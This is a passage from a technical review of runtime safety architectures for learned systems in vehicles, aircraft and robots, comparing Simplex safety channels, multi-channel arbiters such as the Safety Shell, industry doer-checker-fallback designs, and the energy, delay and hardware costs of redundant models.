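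These were demonstrations, and the paper gives no failure rates. The researchers made the side zones smaller than braking distances required, because larger ones would have caused many false stops in a corridor two metres wide. They justified this by noting that the network could not command more than 1 m/s, but the simulated attack removed that limit. Although the rover still avoided a collision, a safety channel should not rely on the component it supervises to work correctly.

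### Safe regions for the current context

A safety channel can be less restrictive if it accounts for present conditions. In the braking example, if the car has good evidence that the road allows at least 6 m/s² of braking, the safety channel can wait until 39 metres to take over. If the evidence is also compatible with 4 m/s², the threshold has to remain at 56 metres.

Jäger and colleagues did this for a robot in their October 2026 paper, using the curvature of the path as the context. Before operation, they divided the possible curvatures into narrow ranges. For each range, they used reachability analysis to find the combinations of distance and heading from which a verified controller could return to the path without going more than 1 metre off it. This took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each version of the controller. During operation, the robot estimates a range for the curvature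 of the path ahead and uses only states that are recoverable throughout that range.

The system also has two verified controllers, one for 1 m/s and one for 1.5 m/s. The main controller stays in charge as long as at least one of them could recover from the predicted state. The slower one can recover from more states, and the system can switch to the faster one during a recovery. In simulations where a fault reversed the steering for three seconds, the robot was on average 0.439 metres off the path at takeover with both controllers available, compared with 0.392 metres with only the faster one, so the main controller could keep control slightly longer. The robot stayed within 1 metre of the path in all 1,000 runs of each setup.

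Predicting one control period (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough in these simulations, where the robot moved exactly as the analysis assumed, but it was not enough on the real robot. The table totals the results across three curvatures and three choices of verified controller.

| Prediction time | Takeovers | Violations of the 1 m limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
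| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 0.50 s | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

The analysis had left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. A longer prediction time compensates by making the takeover earlier, but the researchers chose its length by experiment. The mathematical guarantee applies to the simplified robot, while the real robot's safety depends on a margin that worked in 70 takeovers. The flexibility of having both verified controllers available also created a new way to fail, since all three violations at 0.50 seconds happened in that setup, when the system switched directly to the faster controller.

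In a final test, a neural network trained to imitate a human driver steered the robot around an urban track. With a prediction time of 0.6 seconds, the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of its path in three runs, with about one brief takeover per run. The decision rule took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, in a control period of 50 milliseconds.

The researchers did not test the robot with a single region for all curvatures, so the practical benefit of using the context is unknown. The estimate of the context can also be wrong. To reduce noise, the robot averaged the curvature over a long stretch of path, which can make a sharp bend look gentler than it is. The rule may then rely on a recovery that is no longer possible, as it would in a car if a wet road were classified as dry.

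### Monitors and backups in aircraft

Aircraft designers have long combined less trusted functions with more trusted ones. Fenn and colleagues reviewed which of the standard patterns for doing this still work when the main function is learned.

| Pattern | How it works | What it protects against | Difficulty with a learned function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single channel | One function does the whole job | Nothing beyond that function's own reliability | No widely accepted way to determine its failure rate |
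| Active monitor | A monitor disconnects the output or marks it as invalid | Wrong outputs | The monitor must recognise dangerous errors; the system loses the function after a rejection |
| Backup | A second function takes over when the first reports a failure | Loss of the function | The first function may not notice that it is wrong |
| Monitor and backup | A monitor switches to a conventional backup | Wrong outputs and loss of the function | The monitor and backup must both be highly reliable |

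Whether a monitor is enough or a backup is also needed depends on which is more dangerous, wrong output or no output. For an advisory display, a blank screen may be better than false information, so a monitor could be enough. Flight controls have to keep working, so they also need a backup. In conventional designs, the backup could be the less rigorously developed part. Fenn and colleagues reverse this when the main function is learned, because the backup is the part that engineers can verify.

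The monitor can check the main function's inputs, its outputs, or readings from separate sensors. To check inputs, designers must know which ones the learned function handles badly. To check outputs, they must define a safe output, which is difficult to do without reference to the situation. The monitor should also receive its data independently. If the main function's software prepares the images for both, a mistake in that software can affect both.

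The backup also has to be good enough for the amount of time it will be in use. Dario and colleagues tested three runway monitors that together rejected 41% of ordinary images, so a backup behind a monitor like that would be in use almost half the time.

Fenn and colleagues discuss another design, a collision-avoidance system for drones that uses neural networks for most situations and a conventional lookup table where the networks perform poorly. This saves memory and power, but the table does not protect against unexpected errors in the situations assigned to the networks.

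Fenn and colleagues find compelling evidence that run-time monitoring with a verified alternative works in aviation, and cite work on an automatic system that prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. That system can compare the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain, but a car has no such map of pedestrians.

### When the safety channel cannot detect the danger

The main objection to Simplex concerns its inputs. If the decision rule takes its list of obstacles from a learned detector and the detector misses a pedestrian, the rule has no distance to compare with its threshold and the car does not brake. Fenn and colleagues describe such designs as circular because the system needs trustworthy perception to check whether its perception is trustworthy.

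Isolating the software does not solve this. The rover's neural network steered using the same processed lidar distances as the safety channel, so a wrong distance would have affected both, however well the hypervisor separated them.

Zheng and colleagues recommend that perception components pass on their uncertainty and report "unknown" when they cannot support an answer. If a detector places an obstacle at 60 metres, give or take 10, a cautious rule uses the shortest distance, 50 metres, and brakes because this is below the wet-road threshold of 56 metres. This helps when a detection is inaccurate, but not when the detector misses an object completely, because a missed object has no uncertainty estimate.

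Separate sensors are a stronger reply, but Fenn and colleagues report a counterargument by Jha, Rushby and Shankar, who expect the main system's perception to be "better resourced and more capable" than the monitor's. If so, a monitor that must recognise everything the main system recognises will usually do it worse.

But the monitor can answer an easier question. To avoid a collision, as Salay and Czarnecki note, it may be enough to distinguish objects from empty space, without identifying them. Bansal and colleagues build on an earlier design called Perception Simplex, which does this with lidar and a conventional algorithm. The algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if

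y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. To see what this implies, suppose k is 0.01 and b is 0.2 metres. An obstacle half a metre high is then certain to be detectable only within 30 metres. With the delay and braking rates used above, the car can stop within that distance from 19.6 m/s (71 km/h) on a dry road, but only from 14.3 m/s (52 km/h) on a wet one. The guarantee therefore holds only if the car drives slowly enough for the conditions, and lower obstacles require lower speeds.

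This answers the objection for one kind of danger, an obstacle that is already there. The algorithm cannot recognise a red light or predict that a person on the pavement will step into the road. In the T-junction test described by Fu and colleagues, a check for obstacles would have reacted only once the pedestrian was in the way, which might have been too late.

A channel that knows so little about the scene may also brake for harmless objects. To make this less likely, Bansal and colleagues let the safety channel use some learned information, such as the position of the lane. Safety standards normally forbid this, but Bansal and colleagues argue that it is acceptable under certain conditions, which depend on how the learned functions are connected. They treat lane detection and obstacle detection as independent because neither uses the other's output.

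This independence is only in how the components are connected, so glare on a shared camera can still spoil both results. If the safety channel uses the lane position to decide which obstacles are in the car's way, an error in that position could make the channel ignore a real obstacle just when the main detector has missed it too.

Perception Simplex can also respond in only one way, by stopping the car completely. That is reasonable on a quiet street, but a car that stops in a fast motorway lane may be hit from behind. To leave the lane safely, the backup would have to find a gap in the traffic and steer into it, which takes much more perception and planning than a simple channel can do.

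## Several complete channels and the component that chooses between them

A simple safety channel is not enough where stopping at once is dangerous. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (Törngren, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) gives tunnels and fast motorway lanes as examples. If crossing two lanes and braking on the hard shoulder takes 15 seconds at an average of 20 m/s, the car travels 300 metres in traffic, and the system has to steer it safely all that way.

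A car can carry a second complete channel, with its own planner and its own perception (software that identifies what is on the road from sensor data). The car may need this channel only briefly. TrustMotion's *E/E Architectures on the Way to Level 4* points out that a car can quickly reach a safe place, such as an emergency lane, because it is already on the ground. Törngren and colleagues ask what the system should do when two different channels disagree. The human driver in a road test can judge which channel is wrong, but without a driver, the arbiter (the component that chooses between channels) can only compare them with each other.

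### From one checker to several complete channels

Hanselaar and colleagues compare several designs, including their own, the Safety Shell. A "ghost" in the table is an object that the perception system detects when nothing is there.

| Design | What the system checks the main plan against | What happens after a rejection | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker on one channel | The channel's own perception | The system withholds the plan or limits the commands | Cannot detect an object that this perception missed |
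| Basic monitor | A second, usually simpler perception | A simple fallback, such as emergency braking, takes over | A ghost in the second perception can stop the car |
| Monitor that also compares perceptions | A second perception, which must also agree with the main one | A simple fallback takes over | Harmless differences can stop the car |
| Fused free space | A second perception | A simple fallback takes over | More cautious driving; only one full planner |
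| Two safety perceptions | The main perception and two others | The system brakes or limits the steering | Only one full planner |
| Safety Shell | The perceptions of all channels | Another complete channel takes over if it has a safe plan | Needs several complete channels and a complex arbiter |

In the fused design, the main planner may use only the space that both perceptions report as free. It therefore plans around a ghost from the start, so the monitor does not later reject the plan because of it. The design with two safety perceptions applies Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules from *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017). These rules set minimum distances to other road users, ahead and to the side, based on everyone's speed and assumed ability to brake.

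### How the Safety Shell chooses

In the Safety Shell, engineers rank the channels in advance, for example by comfort. Ten times a second, the arbiter tests every channel's plan against every channel's perception. For each moment in the next few seconds, it multiplies the probability of each harmful event by its severity and adds up the results. If the total risk exceeds a limit, the arbiter calculates the last safe intervention time, which is how long the car could keep following the plan and still avoid the danger by emergency braking. In the published simulations, a plan counted as safe enough if this time was at least 1.9 seconds or if the arbiter predicted no danger.

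The arbiter then applies three rules in order:

1. If a more preferred channel has a safe enough plan and the last switch was at least two seconds ago, it switches to that channel.
2. If the current plan leads to danger, it switches to the most preferred channel with a safe enough plan, but only when the time left has fallen to that channel's "consideration time".
3. Otherwise it stays with the current channel until only 0.4 seconds are left, and then brakes as hard as possible.

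The consideration time gives the current channel a chance to correct itself, which avoids switching at every momentary error. To choose it, engineers can decide how hard the new channel should have to brake for a stationary object:

t = v/(2a) − v/(2a_max),

where v is the car's speed, a is the intended braking and a_max is emergency braking. At 20 m/s with emergency braking of 8 m/s², a channel that should brake at only 3.5 m/s² has to take over 1.6 seconds before the last safe moment. A channel that may brake at 4.5 m/s² can wait until 1.0 second before it.

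In one simulated run, a pedestrian was about to cross the road. Channel 1, the preferred channel, placed the pedestrian far from the car's lane, while channel 2 had the correct position. A check against channel 2's perception showed that channel 1's plan would exceed the risk limit in 1.8 seconds and that the last safe moment to intervene was 1.6 seconds away. This was longer than channel 2's consideration time of 1.5 seconds, so the arbiter did not switch yet. A tenth of a second later, 1.5 seconds were left and channel 1 had not corrected its plan, so the arbiter switched to channel 2, which continued the journey. Without a safe alternative, the arbiter would have waited another 1.1 seconds and then braked hard.

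The arbiter can also lower a channel's priority by shortening its consideration time if its recent plans have often been dangerous. Like the weighting methods for drifting data, this favours whichever channel has been doing better, but the feedback comes from the other channels rather than from correct answers. If most channels share an error, the arbiter could therefore demote the one that is right. Hanselaar and colleagues switched this function off in their simulations because the runs were too short for it to matter.

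### What the simulations found

Hanselaar and colleagues tested four of these designs and an unchecked single channel in ten short driving scenarios, mostly at 18 target speeds from 29 to 90 km/h. They ran the Safety Shell with two and with three channels.

In the first set of tests, only channel 1 had an error. The unchecked channel crashed in 78% of the runs where another vehicle's movement was wrongly predicted and in every run with another type of error. None of the checked designs crashed. The table shows how often the car reached its destination in a reasonable time.

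| Error in channel 1 only | Unchecked | Basic monitor | Fused free space | Two safety perceptions | Safety Shell (2 or 3 channels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong prediction | 22% | 0% | Not tested | 100% | 100% |
| Missed object | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Misplaced object | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dangerous plan | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 100% |

The basic monitor never finished the journey because it switched off the main channel and stopped the car. The fused design coped with perception errors but had no second full planner to replace a dangerous plan. When a pedestrian was walking along the lane ahead, the design with two safety perceptions stopped the car safely but failed to finish the journey because it could not plan a way round.

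In the second set, channels 1 and 2 had the same error. Each cell gives the share of runs that ended in a collision, then the share that reached the destination.

| Same error in channels 1 and 2 | Basic monitor | Fused free space | Two safety perceptions | Safety Shell, 2 channels | Safety Shell, 3 channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong prediction | 72% / 0% | Not tested | 0% / 100% | 72% / 28% | 0% / 94% |
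| Missed object | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 0% / 50% | 100% / 0% | 0% / 100% |
| Misplaced object | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 0% / 100% | 100% / 0% | 0% / 100% |
| Dangerous plan | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 50% | 0% / 50% | 0% / 100% |

When both perceptions missed the same object, every design with only two perceptions crashed in every run. Both designs with a third, unaffected perception avoided all collisions. The three-channel Safety Shell failed to finish only in the prediction test at 90 km/h, where its third channel ran out of time because it could not drive faster than 50 km/h.

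The two designs with three perception systems were equally safe in these tests, so the safety gain came from the third perception system. The Safety Shell's extra planners improved availability because they let the vehicle continue its journey where the other design had to stop.

Hanselaar and colleagues also delayed channel 2's detection of an object that channel 1 missed completely, to between 0.1 and 1.1 seconds before impact. Earlier detection led to fewer crashes in all designs with two perception systems. The two-channel Safety Shell crashed less often than the basic monitor because it could brake along channel 2's evasive path instead of channel 1's path. When channel 1 missed a pedestrian and channel 2 missed a car in the next lane, all the checked designs avoided a collision. The fused design did so fairly smoothly because its planner had information about both objects, while the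 two-channel Safety Shell needed emergency braking.

Finally, they added a ghost pedestrian to the second perception only.

| Result | Basic monitor | Fused free space | Two safety perceptions | Safety Shell (2 or 3 channels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journeys finished, ghost in lane | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Journeys finished, ghost at a left turn | 0% | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Peak braking, ghost in lane | 8 m/s² | 0.6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 0.2 m/s² |
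| Peak braking, ghost at a left turn | 8 m/s² | 3.5 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 3.6 m/s² |

The braking of about 3.5 m/s² at the left turn was not a reaction to the ghost, since the unchecked channel braked about as hard to make the turn.

These percentages do not estimate how often a car would crash in traffic, because Hanselaar and colleagues chose which channels were wrong, and the third channel's perception was always right. The system can reject a plan based on any one channel's perception, so one correct perception is usually enough to prevent a collision. The important unknown is how often all three would be wrong together, and Hanselaar and colleagues know of no method for estimating how much the insufficiencies of different channels overlap.

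Other assumptions favour the designs. Apart from the planted errors, every perception correctly predicted the movement of all detected objects for up to three seconds, including the safety perceptions, which in practice are usually simpler than the main one. The experimenter set the risk limit by their own feeling about what was unreasonable, and the planners were rudimentary. The tests left a way round each ghost, but in a crowded street the channels may reject all of each other's plans and leave the car unable to move. Hanselaar and colleagues suggest giving less weight to doubtful objects, or asking a remote operator once the car has stopped.

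### Why an industry group favours a doer, a checker and a fallback

The Autonomous is a network of companies and researchers that the automotive software company TTTech Auto started in 2019. In late 2023, its working group on safety and architecture published a comparison of designs from research papers and commercial publications. The group judged the designs on availability, reliability, scalability, simplicity, cybersecurity and safety of the intended functionality. According to Fraunhofer's *Architectures for Safe Automated Driving* (2024), the designs that the group found most suitable all combine a doer, a checker and a fallback. The doer drives, the checker assesses the doer's plan, and the fallback takes over if the checker rejects it.

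One reason to use several channels is that the fallback keeps the car under control after a rejection. Another is that they can reduce development costs. ISO 26262 gives safety requirements an integrity level from A to D, and higher levels demand stricter development methods. If sufficiently independent components share a requirement, engineers can develop some of them to a lower level. This is useful for a large learned doer, which would be very hard to develop to the highest level.

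A doer and a checker also avoid a problem with voting on plans. Suppose a van blocks part of the road. One channel plans to pass it, another to wait behind it, and a third to change lanes earlier. All three plans may be safe, but no two agree. In a panel reported in TTTech Auto's *We need to have redundancy*, an expert said that for many driving functions "there isn't a single right answer". A checker needs only criteria for an acceptable plan.

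*Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2026) modelled four of the group's reference designs for motorway driving without human supervision. In the models, complex components failed on average once in 100,000 hours. In the baseline case, 30% of failed components gave wrong outputs and the rest produced no output. If no component could provide a usable plan, the car carried out a stored emergency stop, which succeeded 85% of the time.

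The table ranks the designs over 35,000 hours of operation, about eight years at 12 hours a day. Safety is the probability that the car has not reached a dangerous state, and reliability is the probability that it is still driving.

| Design | After a first failure | Safety | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doer and fallback, each with its own checker | Continues if the doer and its checker still work | Highest | High |
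| Doer and fallback with one shared checker | Stops the car | Second highest by the end | Low |
| AD-EYE: a supervisor limits the doer, and nothing checks the fallback | Stops the car if it notices the failure | Middle | Middle |
| Three channels with a vote | Usually continues | High with few disagreements, lowest with many | Highest with few disagreements, lowest with many |

These results support the working group's preference, but only if three functioning channels often disagree. The highest disagreement rate in the model was once in 10,000 hours. At that rate, about 39% of cars would have a disagreement within 5,000 hours, and about 6% would reach a dangerous state because the emergency stop failed. At the lowest rate, once in a million hours, fewer than 0.1% would reach a dangerous state this way, and voting becomes a strong alternative.

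The model leaves out repairs, so a car with a broken backup keeps driving for thousands of hours. This exaggerates the long-term danger of designs that continue after a failure, since a workshop could replace the broken part. Drago and colleagues had no data on whether components fail more often in one design than in another, so they used the same rates for all. Fog or an unusual vehicle does not cause failures at a constant rate, so the ranking is weak evidence about functional insufficiencies. The ranking is also not independent of the working group, because two of the paper's authors work at TTTech Auto and the parameters follow the group's guidelines.

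### Designs from BMW and Mobileye

BMW's Personal Pilot L3 drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, and the driver may look away from the road. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes its safety concept using a simplified version of the architecture. A comfort channel combines the data from all sensors and normally drives the car. Three safety channels, based on radar, camera and lidar, each track objects and check whether the car is keeping a safe distance for its speed. If at least two of them request emergency braking and the comfort channel has not reacted enough, the arbiter activates the brakes. In the product, the car switches to a safe fallback path when at least two of these checks fail.

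This design can use fairly simple safety channels because its operating domain is narrow. Stopping in the lane is much less dangerous at low speed in a traffic jam than on a fast-moving motorway. Werling and colleagues also assume that the system responds to extreme weather and component failures by asking the driver to take over or carrying out a minimal-risk manoeuvre.

BMW did not get the reduction in development effort that the working group expects from independent components. Werling and colleagues interpret ISO 26262 as allowing a lower integrity level only if each channel can meet the original safety requirement by itself. No sensor channel can do this, because each occasionally misses objects, so BMW had to keep the original level for every channel.

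The fallback channel had a larger role in an earlier BMW design, which was already in road tests when *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) described it. Either of the system's two channels could drive the car. The fallback channel had its own sensors and computer and stayed ready while the main channel was active.

Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, calls its components the primary, the guardian and the fallback. The primary plans a path, the guardian checks that it is safe and feasible, and the fallback takes over if the guardian finds a problem. For a simple decision about whether to brake, this gives the same result as a majority vote. For example, the camera could be the primary, radar the guardian and lidar the fallback. If camera and radar agree, they form a majority. If they disagree, lidar must agree with one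 of them, so following lidar means following the majority. Unlike a majority vote, the arrangement also works for plans when no majority exists, as may happen.

A wrong result requires at least two errors. Either the guardian accepts a bad plan from the primary, or the fallback produces a bad plan after the primary or the guardian has made an error. The protection depends on how often these errors coincide. Mobileye separates its perception into a camera subsystem and a lidar and radar subsystem. It states that the probability of missing a critical object is the product of the two subsystems' probabilities of missing it, which is true only if their errors are independent.

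An example from Werling and colleagues shows how much this assumption matters. In 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, three sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians. Allowing for the small sample, Werling and colleagues estimate miss rates of about 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3%. If the errors are independent, a two-out-of-three vote misses about 1.1 pedestrians in 100,000. But if each sensor has a 10% chance of missing a pedestrian that another has missed, the earlier voting formula gives about 56 in 100,000, roughly 50 times as many. Werling and colleagues assume independence only for a first analysis.

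### When the arbiter is wrong

All the channels depend on the selector, the component that chooses between them. Törngren and colleagues' first design principle is to have no single point of failure, so the selector needs a backup too. The designs that Drago and colleagues modelled run two identical, simple selectors in parallel. At the assumed rate of one failure per million hours, a single selector has a 0.5% chance of failing within 5,000 hours, and the chance that both fail is 0.0025% if their failures are independent. If both fail, the car carries out its stored emergency stop.

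The channel that checks plans can also guard against inconsistent messages. In the design with one shared checker, each selector sends the checker a copy of the commands it received, and the checker compares them with the originals. This can reveal a faulty doer that sends a safe plan to the checker and a different one to the selectors.

Two identical selectors do not protect against a mistake in their shared logic, because both will make the same wrong choice. Drago and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that simple components are fully verified and can fail only by producing no output. Werling and colleagues likewise assume that BMW's voter and arbiter work exactly as specified because both are so simple.

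That assumption is harder to justify for the Safety Shell. With three channels, its arbiter has to test nine combinations of plan and perception every tenth of a second, estimate collision risks and calculate when emergency braking would still work. In a doer, checker and fallback design, the checker does most of this difficult work, and the selector only acts on its verdict. A wrong verdict is dangerous only if the plan the selector then uses is also bad.

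A complex arbiter can rely on outdated assumptions, just as a fixed braking threshold can. In the earlier example of a car at 20 m/s, the last safe moment to brake comes 1.25 seconds sooner on the wet road than on the dry one. An arbiter that assumes a dry road and waits until it calculates that 0.4 seconds are left would therefore brake too late. Adding channels would not help if all their plans were unsafe, because the error is in the arbiter's assumption.

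### Safety against availability

A system can miss fewer obstacles by braking whenever any sensor requests it. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond” / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025* calls this the worst-case approach and contrasts it with Mobileye's primary, guardian and fallback. To compare the two, suppose three sensors make independent errors. Each misses one obstacle in 1,000 and wrongly requests braking on one clear stretch of road in 1,000. Suppose also that one stretch in 10,000 contains an obstacle. The table gives the expected results for a billion stretches.

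| Rule | Missed obstacles | Unnecessary braking |
|---|---|---|
| Brake if any sensor requests it | 0.0001 | About 3 million times |
| Brake if at least two request it | 0.3 | About 3,000 times |

The stricter rule prevents 0.3 missed obstacles but adds about three million unnecessary stops. If more than one in ten million of those stops leads to a comparable crash, for example because the car behind cannot brake in time, the rule causes more crashes than it prevents. Low availability can therefore reduce safety as well as convenience.

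The Safety Shell also lets any channel's perception reject a plan, so each extra channel can add false alarms. It reduces their effect by switching to another plan before it brakes. This explains its good results with ghosts, but switching works only if at least one channel can plan around whatever the others report.

Results from *SafetyNet* (2021) suggest that a fallback can improve both safety and comfort. The system combines a learned planner with a fallback layer that replaces unsafe plans. In simulation, this layer reduced collisions by 95%, close calls by 40% and uncomfortable braking by 92%. But the car also drove more conservatively and made slower progress, with passive behaviour increasing by 29.5%.

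After a component fails, the designer faces the same conflict over a longer period. Stopping at once avoids driving without a backup but may leave the car in a dangerous place, while continuing to a safer place risks a second failure that could leave it without protection. If the remaining channel still works, a reasonable compromise is to let it drive the car to the nearest suitable stopping place and then allow no new journey until the failed component is repaired.

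## What the extra models and channels cost

Spare channels reduce lost journeys and false stops, but the operator pays for them on every journey, even when nothing goes wrong. Hardware and energy costs are the easiest to measure. Data and engineering costs are harder to estimate and continue for as long as the system is in use.

### Delay

If a model takes 20 milliseconds per image, three such models running one after another on one processor take 60 milliseconds, and a car at 20 m/s travels 0.8 metres in the extra 40. The processor can handle only about 17 images a second instead of 50. Three processors bring the delay back to about 20 milliseconds, but they use roughly three times the energy, and the voter still has to wait for the slowest model.

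That wait can be much longer than the computing time. In *Reliability and Performance Evaluation of Two-input Machine Learning Systems*, Wakigami, Machida and Phung-Duc (2023) built a system from small single-board computers to classify handwritten digits. It classifies two versions of each digit, one of them shifted by a pixel, and answers only if the results agree. Of the answers it gave, 99.5% to 99.9% were right, compared with 96.8% for a single input.

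| Arrangement | Response, regular input | Response, irregular input | Pairs compared, irregular input | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One input | 44 ms | 59 ms | – | – |
| Two inputs, two model computers | 310 ms | 1,772 ms | 99% | 12.0 W |
| Two inputs, one shared model computer | 93 ms | 118 ms | 66% | 9.0 W |

Each classification took about 36 milliseconds and each comparison took less than 0.05 milliseconds. With two model computers, most of the delay came from waiting for the second result in each pair, because the two versions of a digit arrived independently. The shared computer avoided long queues by discarding inputs, so a third of the pairs never reached the comparison. A designer who adds a second camera should therefore synchronise it with the first.

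### Energy and memory

In *Ensembles at Any Cost?*, Nitschke, Wegmeth and Beel (2026) used a smart plug to measure the energy consumed by recommender systems in 93 runs. Ensembles were 0.3% to 5.7% more accurate than the best single model, but they increased energy use by 19% to more than 2,500%. In the best case for predicting film ratings, an ensemble of a few strong models reduced the error by 1% and used 19% more energy. On a large set of anime ratings, a similar ensemble reduced the error by 1.2% but used about 21 times the energy, because the best single model used very little.

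The absolute energies in the paper are implausibly low. The idle computer would use the smallest reported amount in about four milliseconds. This looks like a unit error, which would not affect the percentages.

Limited memory can make an ensemble impossible to run. When Nitschke and colleagues tried to rank anime titles on a computer with 32 gigabytes of memory, every ensemble ran out of memory, but the single models ran.

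*Energy-Aware Ensemble Learning for Coffee Leaf Disease Classification* (2026) reports more encouraging results on the energy needed to run an ensemble. Evaluating its whole ensemble once took about 18 times less energy than training one member. After about 18 evaluations, running the ensemble would have used as much energy as training one member, and a busy service would soon pass that point.

### Running the other models only when needed

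Suppose three models need the same amount of computing, and the first has low confidence on 10% of inputs. If the system runs the other two only on those inputs, average computing rises by 2 × 10% = 20% over running one model, instead of 200%. All three models still take up memory, and an image that needs all three still takes 60 milliseconds on one processor, so the deadline has to allow for that.

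The method also depends on the first model having low confidence when it is wrong. If it is wrong on 5% of inputs and confident on two-fifths of those, 2% of all outputs stay wrong however good the other models are.

Kolawole, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Agreement-Based Cascading for Efficient Inference*, use disagreement among several small models as the signal to call a large one. Relative to always using the large model, the average cost is

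k^(1−ρ) γ + d,

where k is the number of small models, γ the cost of one small model as a fraction of the large one's, and d the share of inputs passed on. The parallelism ρ runs from 0, when the small models run one after another, to 1, when running them all costs no more than running one. (One version of the formula in the paper has ρ in place of 1 − ρ, which contradicts the paper's own definition.)

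Suppose three small models run in sequence on every input and pass 30% of inputs on to a large model. If each small model uses a fiftieth of the large model's compute, the system uses on average 36% as much compute as the large model alone. If each uses a fifth, the average is 90%, and it rises to 120% if drift doubles the share passed on. In the worst case, k small models each use as much compute as the large one and pass on every input, so the system uses k + 1 times as much compute as the large model alone.

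Drift can also reduce the share of inputs passed to the larger model, which is more dangerous. Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026), in *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, tested a small image classifier that passes uncertain images to a large one. When they gradually degraded images with blur, snow, fog and other effects, the share passed on fell from 51% to between 34% and 39%, and accuracy fell from 92% to between 80% and 85%. The small model had become more confident as its inputs got worse. Passing on fewer images also lowers computing costs, so an operator who monitored only those costs would have missed the loss of accuracy.

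Mitra and colleagues also report a tenfold cut in emissions on a harder set of clean images, with accuracy falling from 77.1% to 74.4%. This cut is hard to believe because the small model passed 79% of those images to the large one, which should limit the reduction to about a fifth. The emissions are software estimates, and the estimate for the cascade is even lower than the one for the small model alone.

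### Switching models to save energy

A system can also keep one model active at a time and switch models occasionally, instead of running extra models on difficult inputs. *EcoMLS* (Tedla, Kulkarni and Vaidhyanathan, 2024) does this with four sizes of the object detector YOLOv5, using part of the SWITCH test bed. Every second, a control loop checks whether the active detector's energy × (1 − confidence) is higher than expected and, if so, looks for a better detector. In the main setting, 10% of its decisions are random, so that it keeps trying all the detectors. The table gives averages over 25,000 images.

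| Approach | Confidence | Detector energy | Control loop energy | Total | Switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest detector ("nano") | 0.536 | 1.61 J | – | 1.61 J | 0 |
| Second smallest ("small") | 0.611 | 4.33 J | – | 4.33 J | 0 |
| Largest detector | 0.675 | 17.71 J | – | 17.71 J | 0 |
| EcoMLS, 10% random | 0.610 | 2.76 J | 1.29 J | 4.05 J | 160 |
| EcoMLS, 30% random | 0.613 | 2.91 J | 1.04 J | 3.95 J | 313 |
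| Simple switcher | 0.609 | 2.40 J | 1.21 J | 3.61 J | 5 |

EcoMLS used 77% less energy than the largest detector, but it was also less confident. The fairer comparison is with the "small" detector, which had almost the same confidence. EcoMLS saved only 6.5% compared with that detector, because the control loop used nearly a third of the total energy, almost all of it for monitoring. The simple switcher, which updates only its record of each detector's confidence, saved 17%.

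Tedla and colleagues recommend making 10% of decisions at random, although 30% gave higher confidence and used less total energy. They did not measure whether the detections were correct, so an overconfident detector would score well in this test. Their energy tool covers Intel processors and probably leaves out any energy the graphics card used. For this workload, a fixed "small" detector would have used almost as little energy and been much simpler to maintain.

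### Redundant execution in hardware

A separate kind of redundancy protects against errors in the chip, such as a bit flipped by radiation. In CSIRO's *Homogeneous Redundancy* pattern, a system runs identical components and accepts a result only if they agree. CSIRO gives Tesla's driving computer, which has two AI chips, as an example, and lists higher operating cost and slower execution as the drawbacks.

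*Safe-NEureka* (Tedeschi, Ghionda and colleagues, 2026) describes an accelerator (a chip specialised for neural networks) that satellites can switch between two modes. In performance mode, the chip's two halves share the work. In redundancy mode, both halves do the same calculation and repeat it if the results differ. In simulations with 100,000 random faults per test, redundancy mode reduced the share of faults that caused a failure from about 7% to between 0.20% and 0.25%.

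Redundant mode cut throughput by 48% and raised energy use by 88% to 123%. The extra circuits also made the chip 15% larger, whichever mode it runs in. In performance mode, throughput was only 5% below that of an unprotected chip. A satellite could therefore use redundancy for a collision-avoidance manoeuvre and turn it off while sorting photographs. Tedeschi and colleagues cite another design that runs three complete accelerators and uses about three times the energy.

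Designers can reduce the extra computation by protecting only part of the network. Doran and Veljanovska (2024), in *Hybrid Convolutional Neural Networks with Reliability Guarantee*, propose this for recognising stop signs. Their system repeats only the calculations needed to confirm that the sign is octagonal. In their Python test, repeating every multiplication in one layer raised its running time from 302 to 649 seconds. Standard software runs that layer in 0.05 seconds, so only the roughly twofold increase is informative.

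*Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI* (Soroush, Shirazi and Raji, 2025) triplicates only the 1% of a network's weights that contribute most to its output. This adds 2% to the stored weights, compared with 200% for full triplication. Accuracy fell by at most 2% under simulated bit flips, but the published procedure flips bits only in the protected weights. Choosing which weights to protect is the weak point of all such schemes. *ESupNNet* (2026) notes that methods that find critical layers by injecting faults need statistically accurate tests to find the right ones.

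Two copies protect less than three. In *Timing Fragility Aware Selective Hardening of RISCV Soft Processors* (2026), duplicating selected parts of a processor added 23% to its area and 9% to its power. This detected 82% of the errors but corrected none, because comparing two copies does not reveal which one is wrong. Triplicating the selected parts allowed correction but added 58% to the area and 22% to the power. Triplicating the whole processor added about 180% to the area.

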